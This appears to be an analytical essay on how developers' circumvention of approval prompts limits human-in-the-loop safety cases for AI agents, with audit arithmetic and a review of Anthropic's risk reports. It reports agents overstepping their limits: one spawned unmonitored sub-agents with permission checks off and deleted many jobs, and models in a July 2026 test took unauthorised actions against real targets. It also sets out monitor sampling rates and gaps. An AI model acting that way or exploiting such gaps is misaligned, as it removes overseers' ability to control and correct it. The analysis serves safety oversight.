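Suppose 20 of a company's 100 developers turn off their agents' approval prompts, and each of the 20 generates four times as many harmful actions as each of the others, perhaps because they run longer jobs or give their agents wider access. The 20 then produce half of all the harmful actions, so the prompts can reduce the number of harmful actions by at most a factor of two. The limit would be a factor of five if all 100 developers generated harmful actions at the same rate. If the 20 developers' harmful actions are also three times as severe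 on average, they account for three-quarters of the harm, and the prompts can reduce total harm by at most a factor of about 1.3.

A circumvention rate can also overstate how much harm escapes the check. If developers bypass prompts only on disposable machines that hold nothing of value, the quarter of sessions without prompts might account for almost none of the harm, and the check could be nearly as effective as if everyone used it.

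A few exceptions can undermine this. Suppose 25% of sessions run without prompts, and one in 50 of those, or 0.5% of all sessions, is connected to a live system. If these connected sessions are as dangerous as the sessions with prompts, they carry about 0.7% of the potential harm, and the limit is around 150. If each is ten times as dangerous, they carry about 6%, and the limit is 16. A safety case would therefore need good evidence about a very small group of sessions.

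In Anthropic's study of flagged sessions, a model scored the harm in each one from 0 (such as overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (irreversible damage to a whole company). It separately scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic didn't report figures for bypass mode. Scoring a random sample of sessions in a similar way, and recording whether the check was on, could produce an estimate of *c*.

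The scores would need converting first, because an action rated 10 may do thousands of times as much damage as one rated 5. The sample would also have to include harmful actions that the check stopped, because looking only at damage that got through exaggerates the role of circumvention. In the example with *c* at 25% and *d* at 89%, circumvented sessions cause 75% of the harm that still occurs.

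### How many audits does a low rate need?

A check's own log can't show the circumvention rate, because it records a successful fake as compliance. In Mueller and colleagues' study, Tesla drivers' logs even looked better as their attention got worse.

Process engineers face this problem too. Hauge and colleagues describe a gas detector that technicians test by feeding gas through a special port. The detector passes even if its main openings are blocked, so repeating the test would never reveal the fault. The researchers add a separate allowance for failures that testing can't find. An audit of a driver monitor has the same weakness if it uses only the monitor's records. It needs another source, such as independent video of the cabin.

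If auditors can reliably recognise circumvention, 300 independent audits without a case support a rate below about 1% at 95% confidence, because with a true rate of 1% the chance of 300 clean audits would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Dividing three by the number of clean audits gives the approximate upper limit on the rate. Supporting a rate below 5% therefore takes about 60 clean audits, and below 0.1% about 3,000. If auditors find one case in the 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

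The audits have to be independent, and sessions from the same person usually aren't. If an auditor examines 30 sessions from each of ten developers, and each developer either always or never circumvents the check, the auditor has ten independent observations instead of 300. If all ten are clean, the auditor can rule out only circumvention rates above about 26%.

Imperfect audits weaken the result further. If an audit detects circumvention only half the time it is present, 300 clean audits support a rate below 2%, not 1%. Audits that can't detect a good fake provide no upper limit on the rate of faking.

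A small share of sessions can also account for a large share of the harm. If the 1% of sessions that might have escaped the audits carry 10% of the potential harm, the safety case can credit the check with at most a tenfold reduction in harm, not a hundredfold one. Auditors can reduce this problem by sampling sessions in proportion to the damage they could do, so that sessions with access to live systems are audited more often.

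An audit also measures a past circumvention rate, which may have risen since. The share of Claude Code users with an allow rule was rising by about a percentage point a week. A circumvention rate that grew as fast would go from 2% to 5% in three weeks. Hauge and colleagues point out that a safeguard can meet its target on average over a test period while missing it towards the end. An annual average could hide a rise in circumvention in the same way.

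A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the circumvention rate but takes longer to collect. A company that audits 60 sessions a month needs five months to collect 300, and the rate may change in that time. A sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one case if the rate has reached 5%, but only about a 70% chance if it has reached 2%. Monthly audits would therefore catch a large increase fairly quickly but could easily miss a small one.

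### Checks that fail together

Developers often defend a weak check by pointing to the others behind it. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of harmful actions get past both, a hundredfold reduction.

If the same user switches both checks off for 5% of the potential harm, the remaining harm is 5% plus 1% of the other 95%, or just under 6%. The checks then reduce harm by a factor of about 17. Adding a third check of the same quality, which the user also switches off, raises that factor only to about 20. Adding more such checks can't raise it above 20, because the 5% still goes unchecked.

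IEC's 2003 edition requires engineers to include such common-cause failures in the calculation. These failures are easy to overlook in an AI system, where one setting may control several protections.

Anthropic has reported two examples. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's second Risk Report, describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with permission checks turned off. Anthropic wasn't logging or automatically monitoring the employee's AI use, and the new agents also ran outside its monitoring. One of them deleted many jobs, which people discovered when they noticed the jobs were missing.

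Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the permission change. Its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

In the other example, contractors who rated model answers used Anthropic's models for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. This involved about 50,000 people and roughly 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept. Apart from deliberate tests, the search flagged 62, and Anthropic found no sign of worrying misuse in them.

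As far as the commentary shows, no user deliberately defeated a check in either case. But a safety case has to count an unchecked action the same way whether a user, an old instruction or a misconfigured setting caused the check to be missed.

Two checks that depend on the same person's diligence can also fail together, although it's unclear how often. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who reviewed code carefully still often approved at least one type of action without close review, so care with one check doesn't guarantee care with the other. But this doesn't show that the two checks fail independently on the same job, because a tight deadline may lead a developer to rush both.

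### What an honest case would state

A safety case that relies on a human-in-the-loop check should state the circumvention rate it assumes, how the developer monitors that rate, the rate at which the argument no longer holds, and what protects people if that happens. The example below is invented, for a company whose developers approve a coding agent's actions.

| What the case states | Example |
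|---|---|
| Protection claimed | A tenfold reduction in harm from the agent's actions on live systems |
| Catch rate | 95%, measured with planted commands |
| Circumvention rate | 3% of potential harm, which gives a factor of 12.7 |
| Monitoring | 600 sessions a month, chosen in proportion to the harm they could do, from records that developers can't edit |
| Level at which the argument lapses | 5% |
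| Protection after that | The agent loses permission to change live systems until the company has revised the case |

The company needs enough audits to distinguish the assumed circumvention rate from the rate at which the safety case lapses. If the true rate is 3% and the company does 100 audits a month, it would find five or more circumventions in nearly one month in five, and would keep raising false alarms about its own safety case. With 600 audits a month, chance would push the measured rate to 5% in fewer than one month in 100.

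Buhl and colleagues' sketch similarly allows for a set amount of improvement in the model's abilities and requires a new safety case once the model passes that margin. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to monitor whether a case still holds and to revoke certification if new evidence invalidates it, partly because users' behaviour could change substantially after release. A margin for circumvention would extend Buhl and colleagues' idea from the model to its users.

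The plan for responding to a high circumvention rate matters most, because a system can keep running after the argument for its safety has failed. If many drivers are faking attention, a carmaker could withdraw hands-free driving or limit it to certain roads. If a company says only that it will "review the situation", people are left unprotected during the review.

Numbers like these can create false confidence. Hauge and colleagues warn that uncritical calculations can produce extremely good but highly unrealistic figures. Feakins and colleagues worry about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what a company already wanted to do. A developer could assume a circumvention rate of 1% because it is convenient, then proceed as planned.

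The ceiling at least makes such a claim easy for outsiders to challenge. A developer that says human approval reduces harm a hundredfold implies that *c* is below 1%, since even a perfect check couldn't achieve that reduction at a higher circumvention rate. A regulator can then ask to see the 300 clean audits that would support that figure.

Clymer and colleagues go further and propose that outside experts write a "risk case" that argues against the system. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety authorities, including the UK's Ministry of Defence, have reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Outsiders who try to get past a check are still likely to find ways that its designers missed.

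### Do published AI risk reports do this?

No frontier AI company had published a safety case by January 2025, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). That October, Anthropic released a pilot report meant to be roughly a complete case about the risk of its models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic knew of no equivalent from another frontier developer. It followed this with Risk Reports in February and August 2026.

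The August report comes fairly close to stating how much of Anthropic's internal AI traffic goes unchecked. According to the commentary, it lists the share that automated monitors examine after the fact.

| Internal traffic | Share monitored | What the monitor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning from common agent set-ups | All | Model's output only |
| Other extended reasoning that involves tools | 5% | Model's output only |
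| Significant actions by common coding agents | 25% | Request and output |
| Other traffic that involves tools | 0.2% | Request and output |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | Request and output |

A further automated stage filters out false alarms, and researchers then examine about 50 cases a week by hand. This review happens after the event, so it can't stop an individual action as an approval prompt can. It works by exposing behaviour that recurs. At a sampling rate of 25%, the monitor has a 94% chance of checking at least one of ten similar actions. At 0.2%, that chance is 2%, and it takes about 350 similar actions to raise it to 50%.

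In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested several models with internet access and without their normal safeguards, and some took unauthorised action against real targets. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The commentary reports that the incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all occurred in traffic sampled at a rate of 0.2%. If each of the 17 actions had been sampled independently at that rate, the chance of including at least one would have been about 3%.

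Anthropic also acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, and describes them only in an unredacted version. It has good reason to keep the methods private, but it could publish how often employees or agents use them without explaining how they work. The commentary gives no such rate, nor a level of evasion at which Anthropic's argument would no longer hold. Anthropic did have an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spend three weeks attacking the monitoring system. The employee found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

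Anthropic has shown that it will revise a safety case when an assumption fails. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that after Anthropic discovered the missing biological filters, it raised its assessment of the risk in February 2026 from very low to low. The February report hadn't considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic added that the discovery made other, similar problems more likely. Revising the assessment was the right response, but it came after the gap had closed, and readers of the February report couldn't have known from it that its conclusion depended on those filters.

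Outside review can catch weak arguments sooner. METR (2026) examined a different part of the February report, on the risk from AI that automates research, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but hadn't.

The August report covered events up to 15 July. Anthropic published it on 14 August, the day auto mode became the default for many Claude Code users, so any circumvention rate it had given for those users would already have been out of date.
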